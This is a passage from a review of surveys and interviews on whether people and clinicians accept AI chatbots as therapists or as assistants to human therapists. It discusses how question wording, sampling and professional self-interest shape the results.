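A much larger international survey seems to point the other way. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in summer 2023. On average across the countries, 60.6% agreed that they would use an AI service such as a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health challenge. More would use an AI companion for day-to-day support (75.7%), and fewer would let an AI teach their child (49.8%) or act as a doctor and diagnose them (45.3%).

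Yankouskaya and colleagues interpret these answers as willingness to delegate the role of mental health advisor to AI. This reads a lot into the question. Someone who would tell a chatbot about a bad week at work has delegated very little and could still see a therapist about it. The scale also had no middle option, so undecided people had to choose a side. GB News then covered the research under the headline *AI therapy boom as 41% of Britons turn to ChatGPT for counselling*, which presents what people said they would do as something they were already doing.

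Agreement ranged from 33.0% to 85.9% between countries. After adjustment for gender, anxiety, loneliness, optimism, life satisfaction and trust in online information, the countries at the two ends still differed by nearly 30 points across the four roles, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Women were less willing than men to use the chatbot (predicted shares of 63.6% and 71.3%), and people with more symptoms of anxiety were slightly more willing. Trust in online information had the largest effect of any personal trait, but the paper is inconsistent about which end of the trust scale means more trust, so the direction of that effect needs checking.

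*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, a 2023 survey of 205 German adults, found attitudes close to neutral, with an average of 2.82 on a five-point scale where 3 meant "neither". Men were again more favourable. Age made no difference, perhaps because the sample was mostly young and well educated. Experience of therapy, which 77 participants had, also made no difference.

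### People in or near treatment

That last result is somewhat surprising, since people who have experienced therapy might be expected to defend it or to be tired of it. Interviews give a fuller picture of their reasons. For *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 adults with a self-reported diagnosis of anxiety at a Massachusetts health system between December 2022 and February 2023. Twenty-one were positive but hesitant about AI in mental healthcare, and 17 voiced doubts, so at least nine were in both groups.

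Because time ran short, the interviewers asked only 17 people about acceptability. Eleven of them (65%) rejected AI with no human involvement, close to YouGov's 66%. But even if the 17 had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. The sample was not random, since only 29 of the 784 potentially eligible people the researchers identified completed the study. Participants had also just tried a scripted prototype, which may have shaped their answers.

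Most of the 17 participants wanted AI alongside therapy with a person. A 19-year-old woman worried that people would use an app instead of the therapy they needed, or feel confident enough to stop their medication. Almost all expected a human to step in if someone mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming others. Most of those who were otherwise content with no human involvement still wanted it in an emergency, so hardly anyone supported a fully autonomous system. The study excluded people with a history of suicide attempts or psychosis, for whom such emergencies are most likely.

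The few who accepted AI alone gave two main reasons, access and freedom from judgement. A 22-year-old said it would be "better than nothing" when therapists who take a person's insurance are hard to find. A 26-year-old woman said it is easier to write about feelings when no one is there who might judge. More therapists would improve access but wouldn't remove the worry about being judged. Having a clinician read the transcripts might even bring that worry back, since the client could again feel embarrassed in front of someone.

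Twelve of the young people (85%) interviewed for *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* said they would be less anxious about using a chatbot than about seeing a human therapist. Eleven mentioned a chatbot's unlimited capacity and flexibility, and one pointed out that therapy offers one appointment a week while a chatbot is available at night. Only eight were confident that a chatbot would be effective against depression.

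German students were much less favourable in *Students' Perspectives on Digital Psychotherapy* (Robitzsch, Lalgi and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with ten psychology and ten medical students in spring 2024. Nine of the 20 had been therapy patients. Sixteen stressed that human interaction is essential to therapy, and seven distrusted AI in general. Only seven passages across all the interviews favoured an AI replacing the therapist, and the reasons given were constant availability, freedom from judgement and the lack of a therapist nearby. Most of the students accepted AI as a supporting tool. Many of them are training for work that an autonomous agent would take over, so they have a personal stake in the answer.

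Most of each interview was about a different idea, a day clinic whose staff would treat patients online. Even with human staff, all 20 students wanted some meetings in person, and 17 thought digital therapy would harm the relationship between therapist and patient. One said the screen could feel like a wall. This supports the suspicion that some of the discomfort in YouGov's poll has little to do with AI.

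Patients with more serious conditions also miss personal contact. About a third of the 121 Croatian and Bosnian outpatients who rated their psychiatrists above ChatGPT had schizophrenia-related disorders. Arbanas, Badurina and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Psychiatry*, report that the outpatients saw availability and instant answers as a chatbot's main advantages, and the lack of personal contact as its main disadvantage. They rated pharmacists 3.94 out of 5 on average, much closer to ChatGPT's 3.66 than to the psychiatrists' 4.67. Since pharmacists are human too, being human cannot fully explain the psychiatrists' lead. Knowing the patient over time and having expertise in the patient's illness probably also matter.

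The public gives more weight to practical risks than these patients and students do. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,502 US adults about the risks of AI mental health tools. A lack of human understanding or emotional nuance came first at 53%, closely followed by inaccurate or harmful advice (50%) and privacy or data security (49%). Fewer people chose a lack of empathy (42%) or generic answers (35%), and 8% saw no major risks. People's concerns also depend on their situation. For *Applicable Scenarios, Desired Features, and Risks of AI Psychotherapists in Depression Treatment* (2026), Xian, Yan and colleagues collected written answers from 452 online respondents in 2023. Those with more severe depression put more emphasis on precise care and quick access, while those who saw more stigma in treatment put more on privacy.

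### Clients who already use chatbots

Clients of It's Complicated, a European therapy platform, mostly want to keep their therapists, although many also use AI. *It's Complicated AI Report 2025* reports that 52.4% of clients had used AI tools for their mental health or well-being, for example to reflect or prepare between sessions. The platform's blog post *When AI Entered the Therapy Room* reports that 82% rejected even partial replacement by AI. It also puts AI use at more than 60%, so the platform's exact figures need some caution. The sample also limits what can be concluded from the 82%, because people who find a therapist through a therapy platform are unlikely to want to do without one.

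The platform's 2026 survey covered 324 clients and people looking for therapy. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) reports that 47% of the clients who use AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, while 13% found it harder. But 69% of clients worried that AI reinforces their thinking instead of challenging it. One client in Portugal found it comforting to write out thoughts to a chatbot but easily got stuck going over them. For such a client, the ease of talking to a chatbot is part of the problem, because a therapist would eventually interrupt.

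Balick also cites the evidence most favourable to replacement, a 2025 US survey by Sentio, a nonprofit that trains therapists. Among chatbot users who had also seen a human therapist, more than a third found the chatbot more helpful and about a quarter found it less helpful. Unlike most poll respondents, these people had tried both. However, people disappointed by therapy have more reason to turn to a chatbot, and people whose therapy went well may never have tried one, so the survey cannot show how a typical client would compare the two.

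People in distress are more likely to use AI for mental health support, whatever they think of it as a substitute for a therapist. Sentio's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* reports that 48.7% of respondents who used AI and reported having mental health problems were using language models for therapeutic support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, rising to almost half among those in severe psychological distress. These figures cover only people who already use AI, so the shares for the whole population would be lower.

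### How the wording changes the answer

Estimates of use depend heavily on a question's wording and setting. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 4% of US adults had used AI-powered tools for mental health or emotional well-being. A month later, Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* found that 22% had used an AI tool for mental health or emotional support. The two descriptions are almost the same, but YouGov had first asked about "AI-powered health and wellness tools", which may have made people think of specialised apps. Verasight's question was part of a survey on AI adoption, where ChatGPT comes to mind more easily.

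Fewer people say they use AI for "therapy" than for "support", which is a broader term. In spring 2026, 6% of Americans told YouGov they had used AI for therapy, 25% for advice on a personal matter and 14% for companionship. A woman who asks ChatGPT whether to leave her husband could reasonably answer yes to any of the three questions, or only to the one about advice. Young adults' use also looks much higher under the broader term. Sentio cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 28% of people aged 18 to 29 had turned to chatbots for mental health support.

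Questions about willingness vary just as widely. YouGov found 23% comfortable with an AI therapist rather than an in-person visit, while 60.6% in the 35-country survey would talk to a chatbot about a minor problem. The word "minor" probably raises agreement because it excludes the crises that most worry people. "Chatbot" also doesn't imply a professional's role, as "therapist" does, and "rather than" implies giving something up. But the lowest of these figures came from a question that mentioned no alternative. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, only 11% were open to using AI tools for their mental health and 49% were reluctant, with the rest in the middle or undecided. To separate the effects of these words, a pollster would have to give different versions of the question to random halves of one sample.

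For the question of replacement, the most important wording is "rather than," because it makes respondents choose between two kinds of care instead of only giving an opinion about a tool. YouGov offered that choice without stating a price or waiting time for the in-person visit. Some respondents may have imagined an affordable appointment next week and others a four-month wait, but YouGov counted their answers together.

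## What clinicians say about AI therapists

Between January and April 2026, three American professional associations asked psychologists, psychiatrists and counsellors about AI and mental health. Many in each group expect harm. The associations asked about the risks of chatbots, their effect on society and what patients may one day prefer. None of the published results include the question YouGov asked the public, about an AI therapist instead of an in-person visit, so readers have to infer clinicians' views on replacement.

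### Three surveys of American professionals

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports on a survey emailed in April 2026 to a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists. The survey was completed by 1,242 psychologists, a completion rate of 6.3%. Random selection gives only weak protection against a skewed sample when more than nine in ten people do not reply, and psychologists with strong feelings about chatbots were probably more likely to take part.

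Of those who did, 97% said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, and 89% that they may inadvertently encourage self-harm. Both statements are about what may happen, so the figures don't measure how common psychologists think these harms are. The 94% who said that today's chatbots cannot treat conditions with enough nuance came closer to judging whether AI could replace therapists, though only for current products. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, said in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that psychologists do not oppose building on the technology, but that nothing on the market yet has the necessary expertise and safety.

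Only 24% said that patients will one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. A psychologist could expect patients to prefer a chatbot because it flatters them and still think they would be worse off. Forty percent were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available. Colby made the same case in 1966, and a psychologist can accept it while opposing replacement. Views also depended on the patient, as 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain patients using them, so at least 47% held both views.

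In the same survey, among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. However, 36% reported some dependency on a chatbot among these patients, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, and a single patient may be enough to put a psychologist in the 15%. If each psychologist had ten such patients and answered yes after seeing one case, the 15% would correspond to about 1.6% of patients and the 36% to about 4.4%, while the 68% and 41% would correspond to about 11% and 5%. The survey also can't show whether chatbots caused the delusions or whether patients already prone to delusions talked to chatbots.

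Psychiatrists, who are physicians and can prescribe medication, were more divided. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reports on more than 2,000 practising members in the US and Canada, out of a total membership of over 40,400. Asked about AI-assisted therapy and treatment, 40% said it was riskier than traditional strategies, 38% said it would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain. The first two answers are compatible, since AI assistance could add risk and still make professionals more effective. The question was about assistance, so the answers do not show what psychiatrists think of an autonomous agent. According to the association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), 40% of respondents had not used AI in their practice, so many were judging it without that experience.

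The clinicians' answers varied by disorder. A majority thought AI would be useful in treating anxiety (59%), depression (54%) and addiction (51%). They split evenly on post-traumatic stress disorder, and 59% thought AI would not be useful for eating disorders. Most also supported regulation, with 77% in favor of requiring mental health and therapy apps to get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, and 86% in favor of evidence-based standards. This support suggests that many are open to AI in treatment, though some may favor an approval process because it could keep AI out.

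Counsellors were the most pessimistic. In the American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026), nearly 71% of more than 770 counsellors expected AI to decrease overall mental health, compared with 50% of psychiatrists. Yet only about 42% disagreed that AI therapy platforms will help people with addiction, and 38% disagreed that AI is effective for depression. These answers are consistent if counsellors worry mostly about AI outside therapy. More than 53% strongly agreed that AI agents can lead to social withdrawal, and 77% were concerned about exploitation in romantic relationships with chatbots. The 71% figure is therefore weak evidence of what counsellors think of AI therapists.

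The counsellors' sample was also the least representative, because any member of the American Counseling Association could choose to answer. The association issued an open call with the television station NBC New York, and DePaul University's *Share Your Insights on the Impact of AI on Mental Health* (2026) relayed it. The station's journalists planned news stories on subjects such as AI and suicide, and the invitation, NBC New York's *OPINION SURVEY OF AMERICAN COUNSELING ASSOCIATION MEMBERS*, told counsellors that their opinions could act as an "early warning". It also mentioned AI's potential benefits, but counsellors with a worrying story had more reason to answer 35 questions than those who had noticed nothing.

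In its announcement, the association also misdescribes some of the results. It says that more than 52% of consumers have used AI to diagnose themselves and that nearly 48% have used it in place of a professional counsellor. The respondents were professionals, so these cannot be shares of consumers. They are probably the shares of counsellors who know of at least one client who has used AI in that way.

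### Clinicians, patients and the public on one scale

The associations asked different questions of different professions, and none asked patients the same questions. Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn asked both clinicians and patients the same questions. Between July 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 658 clinicians, 451 patients and 520 members of the American public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The patients were in therapy or waiting for it, and the public sample matched the US census on age, sex and ethnicity.

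Each person rated three services: a text chatbot, an AI avatar that looks and speaks like a human, and therapy with a human by video. The questionnaire has 17 items based on the UTAUT model of technology acceptance, plus one on intention to use the service. Scores run from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Across all three groups, the chatbot averaged 2.92, the avatar 2.81 and video therapy 3.81. The table gives each group's scores for the chatbot.

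| Rating of the chatbot (1–5) | Clinicians | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality of therapy | 2.45 | 2.43 | 2.57 |
| Human connection | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| Ease of use | 3.11 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Convenience | 3.50 | 3.82 | 3.77 |
| Intention to use | 2.53 | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Overall acceptance | 2.86 | 2.89 | 2.98 |

The groups hardly differ. Group membership accounts for 0.4% of the variation in scores (eta squared, η² = 0.004). The widest gap, between clinicians and the public, is 0.12 points, an effect size of about 0.15. With a gap that small, a random member of the public would rate the chatbot higher than a random clinician would about 54% of the time. The gap between the chatbot and video therapy is more than seven times as large, and a random rating of video therapy would be higher than a random rating of the chatbot about 81% of the time.

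Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn found that the public accepted chatbots significantly more than clinicians did (p = 0.029). They also report that the public accepted chatbots significantly more than patients did, but their table gives p = 0.224 for that comparison, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The gap between clinicians and the public disappeared when they adjusted for age, although group differences returned when they compared people of similar ages. The gap also disappeared when they adjusted for positive attitudes towards AI in general, which predicted acceptance of the chatbot far better than group membership did.

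Clinicians scored the chatbot lower than patients did on ease of use and convenience but, surprisingly, expected almost exactly the same quality of therapy from it. If their training had shown them faults that patients miss, or if they wanted to protect their work, they should have scored its quality lower too. Perhaps some clinicians pictured fitting the chatbot into their own practice, while patients pictured typing to it at home.

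The survey instructions probably raised everyone's scores. Respondents read that AI-based therapists are available at any hour and that most people who use the chatbot find it like texting a human therapist. The second claim is part of what respondents were supposed to judge. Clinicians may have discounted it more than the other groups did, or all three groups may have accepted it. Testing this would require a version of the survey without the claim. Even with this encouragement, all three groups scored the chatbot slightly below neutral.

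The comparison is also limited because respondents saw only pictures and short descriptions of the services. Everyone rated video therapy last, and the researchers did not ask about in-person therapy. Their clinicians also differ from the licensed psychologists in the American Psychological Association's sample: they averaged five years of experience and could qualify through past work in mental health, and only 341 of the 658 said they were providing mental health care at the time.

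### What psychotherapists want to control

Practising psychotherapists reject replacement much more firmly when asked about it directly. For *Investigating psychotherapists’ attitudes towards artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Wagner and Schwind (2025) emailed 2,607 addresses in Germany and received 181 completed questionnaires from licensed psychotherapists, most of them behavioural therapists. When asked whether AI could eventually replace a human psychotherapist, one respondent said yes, 171 said no and nine were unsure. The paper doesn't report these counts, but they are the only ones that fit its test statistic. On average, respondents rated AI's value for empathic support at 1.77 out of 6.

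Their answer is again a prediction, and a questionnaire of this kind cannot explain it, though interviews come closer. For *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 American psychotherapists for about an hour each between January and May 2025. They describe the therapists' trust in generative AI as conditional, mainly on keeping a "hand on the wheel". The therapists relied on the software when they could choose what went into it, check what came out and delete the result.

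Confidentiality explains part of this. One therapist trusted a note-taking tool because he could delete session transcripts from it, and said he would stop trusting it if the company charged extra for deletion. Another would not let software record sessions because she did not understand how it stored what her clients said. Therapists owe their clients confidentiality no matter which company holds the data, so a therapist who loses control of the data is still responsible for it but cannot protect it.

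The therapists also wanted to choose which tasks AI did. They were fairly relaxed about using it for brainstorming and homework sheets, where they could easily correct a mistake. They mostly kept case conceptualisation for themselves. This is the therapist's working explanation of what is wrong, what causes it and what might help, and every later treatment decision depends on it. One therapist said she relies on people for this, not ChatGPT. An autonomous agent would have to form its own explanation or proceed without one, and she would accept neither.

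The third concern was the relationship between client and therapist. One therapist compared a client's bond with a chatbot to a fan's attachment to a celebrity who does not know the fan exists. A second said that when she takes a deep breath, a client unconsciously does the same. A third feared a "thumbs up" version of therapy in which clients hear what they want to hear, although learning to tolerate feeling bad is often part of the work. Mitch Prinstein, an adviser to the American Psychological Association, likewise told Scientific American that therapy involves "gentle friction" that chatbots do not provide.

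One of the 18 therapists had seen the opposite. After an argument with his roommate, a client asked ChatGPT for advice, and it suggested that he apologise. The therapist thought he might have been very angry with her if she had suggested it, whereas there was little point in being angry with a computer. She concluded that AI might be able to challenge some clients more directly than a therapist can without damaging the relationship. Her client was already in therapy, however, so she could discuss the advice with him afterwards. Most of the favourable examples in the interviews also involved clients who could discuss the chatbot's advice with a therapist, and the therapists trusted chatbots less when they imagined clients using them without anyone to talk to about it.

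They also distrusted the organisations that might take the decision away from them. One expected insurers to promote AI as a cheaper and quicker fix. Another noted that a chatbot that can talk to a thousand people a day would appeal to insurers, and suspected that start-ups marketing their products as assistants really intend to replace therapists. So a therapist might be content with a tool but still oppose its introduction because they expect an employer to use it differently.

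Kuang and colleagues point out that therapists who write careful prompts may feel in control without noticing that the model's replies confirm what they already believed. Agreement from software can then feel like a second opinion. The 18 participants were volunteers who were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, and most had ten years of experience or less. The interviews show what some therapists want and why, but not how common each view is.

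### Protecting patients or protecting jobs

The clinicians who answered these surveys would compete with an autonomous therapy agent, so they have a reason to doubt it whatever its quality. Concern for patients and concern for jobs often appear together. In March 2026, about 2,400 therapists, social workers and psychologists at Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan and care provider, held a one-day strike in Northern California. In *2,400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday, March 18* (2026), their union, NUHW, accused Kaiser of using AI to replace therapists' work and of reducing the quality of care. Kaiser called the claim false and said that AI would not replace human assessment or make care decisions, according to AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*. KQED reported that a San Francisco supervisor then proposed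 that the city urge Kaiser to promise in its contract to use AI to help therapists, not replace them.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation announced in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that a new ban on AI therapy would protect patients from unqualified products and protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers.

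Some of the survey results are consistent with self-interest, but they have other possible explanations. The 40% of psychologists who were hopeful about chatbots were thinking of patients with no professional available, where a chatbot would not take anyone's work. Someone who believed that a chatbot is worse than a therapist but better than nothing would give the same answer. Counsellors, who earn their living mainly by talking with clients, were more pessimistic than psychiatrists, who can also prescribe drugs. Fear of losing work could explain this difference, but so could the open invitation used to recruit the counsellors.

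Other results suggest that self-interest does not explain clinicians' doubts about chatbots. In the study by Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn, clinicians also gave video therapy with a human the lowest scores of the three groups, even though it keeps therapists in work. The groups differed more over video therapy than over the chatbot. People with no jobs at stake share some of the clinicians' worry. Kikuchi and colleagues found that Americans, on balance, think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress.

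No study has directly measured whether fear of being replaced leads therapists to reject AI. Wagner and Schwind suggest that German therapists may reject it as a defence against this fear, but their questionnaire did not ask about fear. A 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, does report that German psychologists expressed fears of becoming obsolete. Kuang and colleagues conclude instead that their participants worried more about clients losing human connection than about losing work themselves. Their evidence comes from interviews, in which people rarely volunteer that they are protecting their income.

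The clinicians' best defence is that they see failures their clients do not. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, and it helps him work out how they do it. He would probably call the conversation helpful, but his psychiatrist would call it dangerous. In Sentio's survey, 9% of people who used language models for mental health support reported harmful or inappropriate responses. That figure leaves out harmful replies that users welcomed. It also does not refute psychologists' reports, because the psychologists' association counted psychologists rather than users.

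Clinicians don't see many of the people who use chatbots for mental health. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* reports that nearly 60% of adults who used a chatbot for this purpose did not follow up with a professional, and that uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI tools. Some of those who did not follow up may have felt better and needed nothing more, while others may have got worse without anyone noticing. Because clinicians meet neither group, their experience could make chatbots look more or less harmful than they are.

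A blind comparison would help show whether clinicians' criticisms of AI therapists come from expertise or self-interest. Researchers could give clinicians transcripts of sessions with human therapists and with AI, hide which is which, and ask them to mark missed warnings and bad advice. Other clinicians could review the same transcripts with labels. If clinicians marked the AI down only when they knew it was AI, prejudice or self-interest would be the more likely explanation. If those who saw no labels still found more failures in the AI sessions, that would support clinicians' claim that the faults are real. The Washington Examiner's *Should you trust AI chatbot therapists?* reports a step in this direction, in which computer scientists at Brown University worked with three licensed psychologists and seven trained counsellors to find out whether chatbots break professional standards. But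 they assessed only chatbots, so we don't know how many violations the same people would find in sessions with human therapists.

Clinicians could agree in a blind test and still be wrong about what harms people. A stronger study would ask them to name the clients they expect to get worse, ask clients how they think they are doing, and then follow everyone for six months, recording symptoms and emergency visits. If the clinicians' warnings predicted trouble that the clients had not expected, that would show that clinicians notice something clients miss. Comparing clinicians who have long waiting lists with those who are short of clients would test the other explanation, because therapists with full diaries have less reason to fear losing work to a chatbot.

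BenefitsPRO's *23K Kaiser nurses join therapists on strike over mental health AI concerns* (2026) reports the union side's claim that therapists are seeing more patients who needed to be seen immediately or belonged in a different treatment programme. Some of the evidence needed to test this claim may already exist. An independent auditor could compare appointment records from before and after Kaiser changed its procedures, counting the patients who waited too long or had to move to another programme. A clear rise would support the therapists' complaint, regardless of what they stood to gain by making it.

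## How people judge AI that assists a human therapist

Many people who reject an AI therapist are more willing to have AI help a human one, but how much more willing depends on the kind of help. Clients and clinicians judge software that books appointments very differently from software that drafts the therapist's next sentence.

### Five arrangements in Germany

In *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, a master's thesis submitted in Darmstadt, Lukas (2024) asked 444 members of the German public and 351 mental health specialists to rate the same five arrangements from 1 to 5, separately for counselling, diagnosis and treatment. In one arrangement, the specialist uses AI as an additional expert. In another, the AI exchanges emails or chat messages with the client, and the specialist monitors it and corrects it if necessary. The table shows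 the share of each group who strongly agreed, meaning they answered 4 or 5.

| Arrangement | Counselling: public (%) | Counselling: specialists (%) | Treatment: public (%) | Treatment: specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in person | 81.5 | 94.0 | 86.5 | 93.7 |
| Specialist at a distance | 69.6 | 86.0 | 56.1 | 49.0 |
| Specialist using AI | 45.7 | 25.6 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| AI controlled by a specialist | 50.5 | 20.2 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
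| AI only | 33.1 | 12.0 | 17.6 | 4.6 |

People accept AI treatment more readily when a specialist controls it, but fewer than half strongly agree with it even then. Specialist control raises strong agreement from 17.6% to 41.4% among the public and from 4.6% to 12.8% among specialists. Adding AI to a specialist's treatment has a larger effect in the opposite direction, lowering strong agreement from 86.5% to 38.1% among the public and from 93.7% to 16.2% among specialists. Respondents rated each arrangement separately, so these shares show how many people would accept it, not how many would choose it over the others.

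For counselling, the public slightly preferred the supervised AI (Category D in Imel's scheme) to the specialist using AI (Category C), while specialists ranked them the other way round. The public's average ratings were 3.25 and 3.19, an effect size of only about 0.05. For treatment, their ratings were almost equal (3.04 and 3.02). Lukas reports a significant difference among the respondents most eager to use a mental health chatbot.

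Clients and specialists also have different things to gain. A supervised companion gives clients something to write to between sessions, while they may notice no benefit from AI that only advises the specialist. For specialists, the companion means more messages to check and responsibility for sentences they did not write, whereas they can ignore an AI adviser. Checking also makes the chatbot less appealing if a specialist has to approve each reply first, because clients no longer get an answer at two in the morning. The survey did not specify whether replies needed prior approval, and Lukas concedes that respondents may have pictured the companion in different ways.

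Neither sample represents its population. Lukas recruited members of the public through a university mailing list, personal contacts, social media, a research platform and a paid online panel. About half were under 35, and more than half had a degree. On a two-question screening test, 45% scored high enough to suggest an anxiety problem, compared with about 5% in a large German cohort study. The participants may therefore resemble the people most likely to try an AI companion, but they are probably more open to one than Germans in general. Lukas did not ask whether they had ever had therapy, so the results cannot show what clients think.

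To reach specialists, Lukas sent about 6,000 emails and contacted 75 organisations. Some recipients replied angrily because the leaflet mentioned AI. If others did not reply for the same reason, support among German specialists is even lower than the table shows.

### When AI helps with the therapist's words

Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell tested a narrower kind of assistance, in which AI helps the therapist communicate. In their vignette study, published in August 2026, 201 adults rated how acceptable they found therapy with and without this help on a scale from 1 to 7, according to Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*. Therapy without AI scored 6.57. When the therapist disclosed the help, therapy scored 3.68 in text chats and 3.48 in live remote sessions. When the therapist hid it, the scores were 1.77 in text chats and 1.92 in live remote sessions.

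Disclosed help therefore scores a little below the neutral point of 4, and hidden help scores close to the bottom of the scale. Most of the drop occurs even when the therapist discloses the help. In text chats, disclosed help lowers the score by 2.89 points, about 60% of the 4.80-point drop for hidden help. In live sessions, the share is about 66%. The scale may understate the effect of secrecy, because a score of 1.8 has little room to fall. Participants' willingness to continue therapy followed a similar pattern.

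Survey participants who read about hidden AI help know about it, but a real client would not. The lowest scores, which hidden help received, therefore predict how clients would react on finding out. Until then, they might not react. Shaw and Bell surveyed the general population, and people looking for a therapist might answer differently. A large difference is less likely, though, because participants with and without experience of therapy gave similar ratings. Those familiar with therapeutic chatbots were slightly more positive about disclosed help.

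People are far more comfortable with AI doing office work than with AI taking part in treatment. Qualifacts, a company that sells record-keeping software to mental health providers, announced a national survey under the title *77% of Americans Embrace AI in Behavioral Health*. According to BriefGlance's *AI in Mental Health* (2026), 74% of respondents were comfortable with AI handling tasks such as scheduling, billing and reminders, but 60% were concerned about AI transcribing a doctor's or therapist's appointment. Only 10% would trust a recommendation that came from AI alone, and 37% would trust one if a human provider reviewed and presented it. The 77% in the title therefore includes many people who would accept AI only for office work.

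A likely explanation is that clients want more than information from a therapist's words. "That sounds lonely" can comfort someone because it shows that the therapist has listened and understood. The sentence shows this less clearly if software drafted it, even if the therapist agrees with every word. An appointment reminder isn't a sign of understanding, so the client loses nothing when software sends it. Shaw and Bell did not include a vignette about scheduling or notes, so this contrast comes from comparing separate surveys with different questions.

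Some clients make the same distinction. One participant in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* had no problem with AI helping to confirm the right evidence-based treatment, comparing it to a therapist looking something up, but would dislike AI answering in the therapist's place. *I Don't Trust AI* (Bates, Antor and colleagues, 2026) collected written answers from 14 students at a university in the American Midwest who had recently had counselling. Several were happy for AI to do scheduling and invoicing but rejected any role for it in the therapeutic conversation. The group is too small and too similar in age and background to show how common these views are.

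The phrase "specialist using AI" in the German survey covers both sides of this distinction. Some respondents may have imagined a program that helps with a diagnosis, and others a therapist reading from a screen. That could help explain why the public's average rating for treatment, 3.02 out of 5, was almost exactly neutral.

### What clinicians already use AI for

In a September 2025 American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,700 psychologists, 56% had used AI to support their work in the past year, up from 29% in 2024, according to heise online's *AI in psychotherapy*. The most common uses were help with emails and similar writing (52%), creating content (33%), summarising notes or articles (32%) and taking notes (22%). Among the psychologists who used AI, only 8% used it to support diagnosis and 5% to provide chatbot help for patients.

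Therapists in other samples have used AI for work closer to the treatment itself. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, surveyed 766 professionals from 30 countries who provide psychotherapy, and 418 (54.6%) had deliberately used a generative AI tool in their practice. Treatment planning was the most common purpose, at 41.9% of users, just ahead of administration (41.4%) and educational material for clients (39.7%). The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy (2026), in *A Report of the AI and Psychotherapy Work Group*, also lists case conceptualisations among the things psychologists already generate with AI. The American therapists whom Kuang and colleagues interviewed mostly kept case conceptualisation for themselves.

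A treatment plan shapes every later session, but the client may never learn that AI helped to write it. Asking only whether AI is used in the dialogue would therefore miss one of its most important uses. Blease and colleagues also found that 85% of the AI users had used ChatGPT, a general assistant, and that 81% of all respondents had received no professional training in AI. They recruited participants through professional networks, so these figures are not worldwide averages.

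Psychologists' worries about AI have grown along with their use of it. In the American Psychological Association's survey, 67% were worried about data breaches, up from 59% a year earlier, and 60% about inaccurate output, up from 44%. Still, clinicians who use AI tend to be more comfortable with it than those who don't. Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues surveyed 62 US clinicians in late 2024 for *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care*. Ten of the 18 who used AI were comfortable with it in assessment and treatment planning, compared with 7 of the 43 who did not. Using AI may have reassured the ten, or they may have started using it because they were already comfortable with it.

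Stephenson and colleagues also asked which uses looked promising for the next two years. The table shows the shares who said yes and no; the rest said "maybe". The researchers deliberately left "AI" undefined, so the second column describes the usual form of each task.

| Task | What the AI usually does | Who sees the result | Yes (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding or billing | Turns session records into codes for payment | Clinic, insurer | 53 | 12 |
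| Intake | Collects a new client's problem and history | Clinician | 38 | 34 |
| Notes | Records the session and drafts the clinical note | Clinician, then anyone with access to the record | 38 | 39 |
| "Nudges" to the clinician | Comments on the session or prompts the clinician during it | Clinician, perhaps a supervisor | 26 | 49 |
| Messaging with clients | Drafts or sends messages | Client | 28 | 43 |
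| Chatbot with a licensed clinician involved | Talks with the client | Client, clinician | 23 | 44 |
| Chatbot without a licensed clinician | Talks with the client | Client | 11 | 79 |

Support is highest for billing and lowest for a chatbot working alone. Involving a clinician cuts opposition to chatbots from 79% to 44%, but support rises only from 11% to 23%, which resembles the German specialists' view of supervised AI. With about 60 respondents, the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, so the differences between the middle rows may be due to chance. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with OPTT Health, and the team recruited partly through OPTT's networks and mailing lists.

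### Intake

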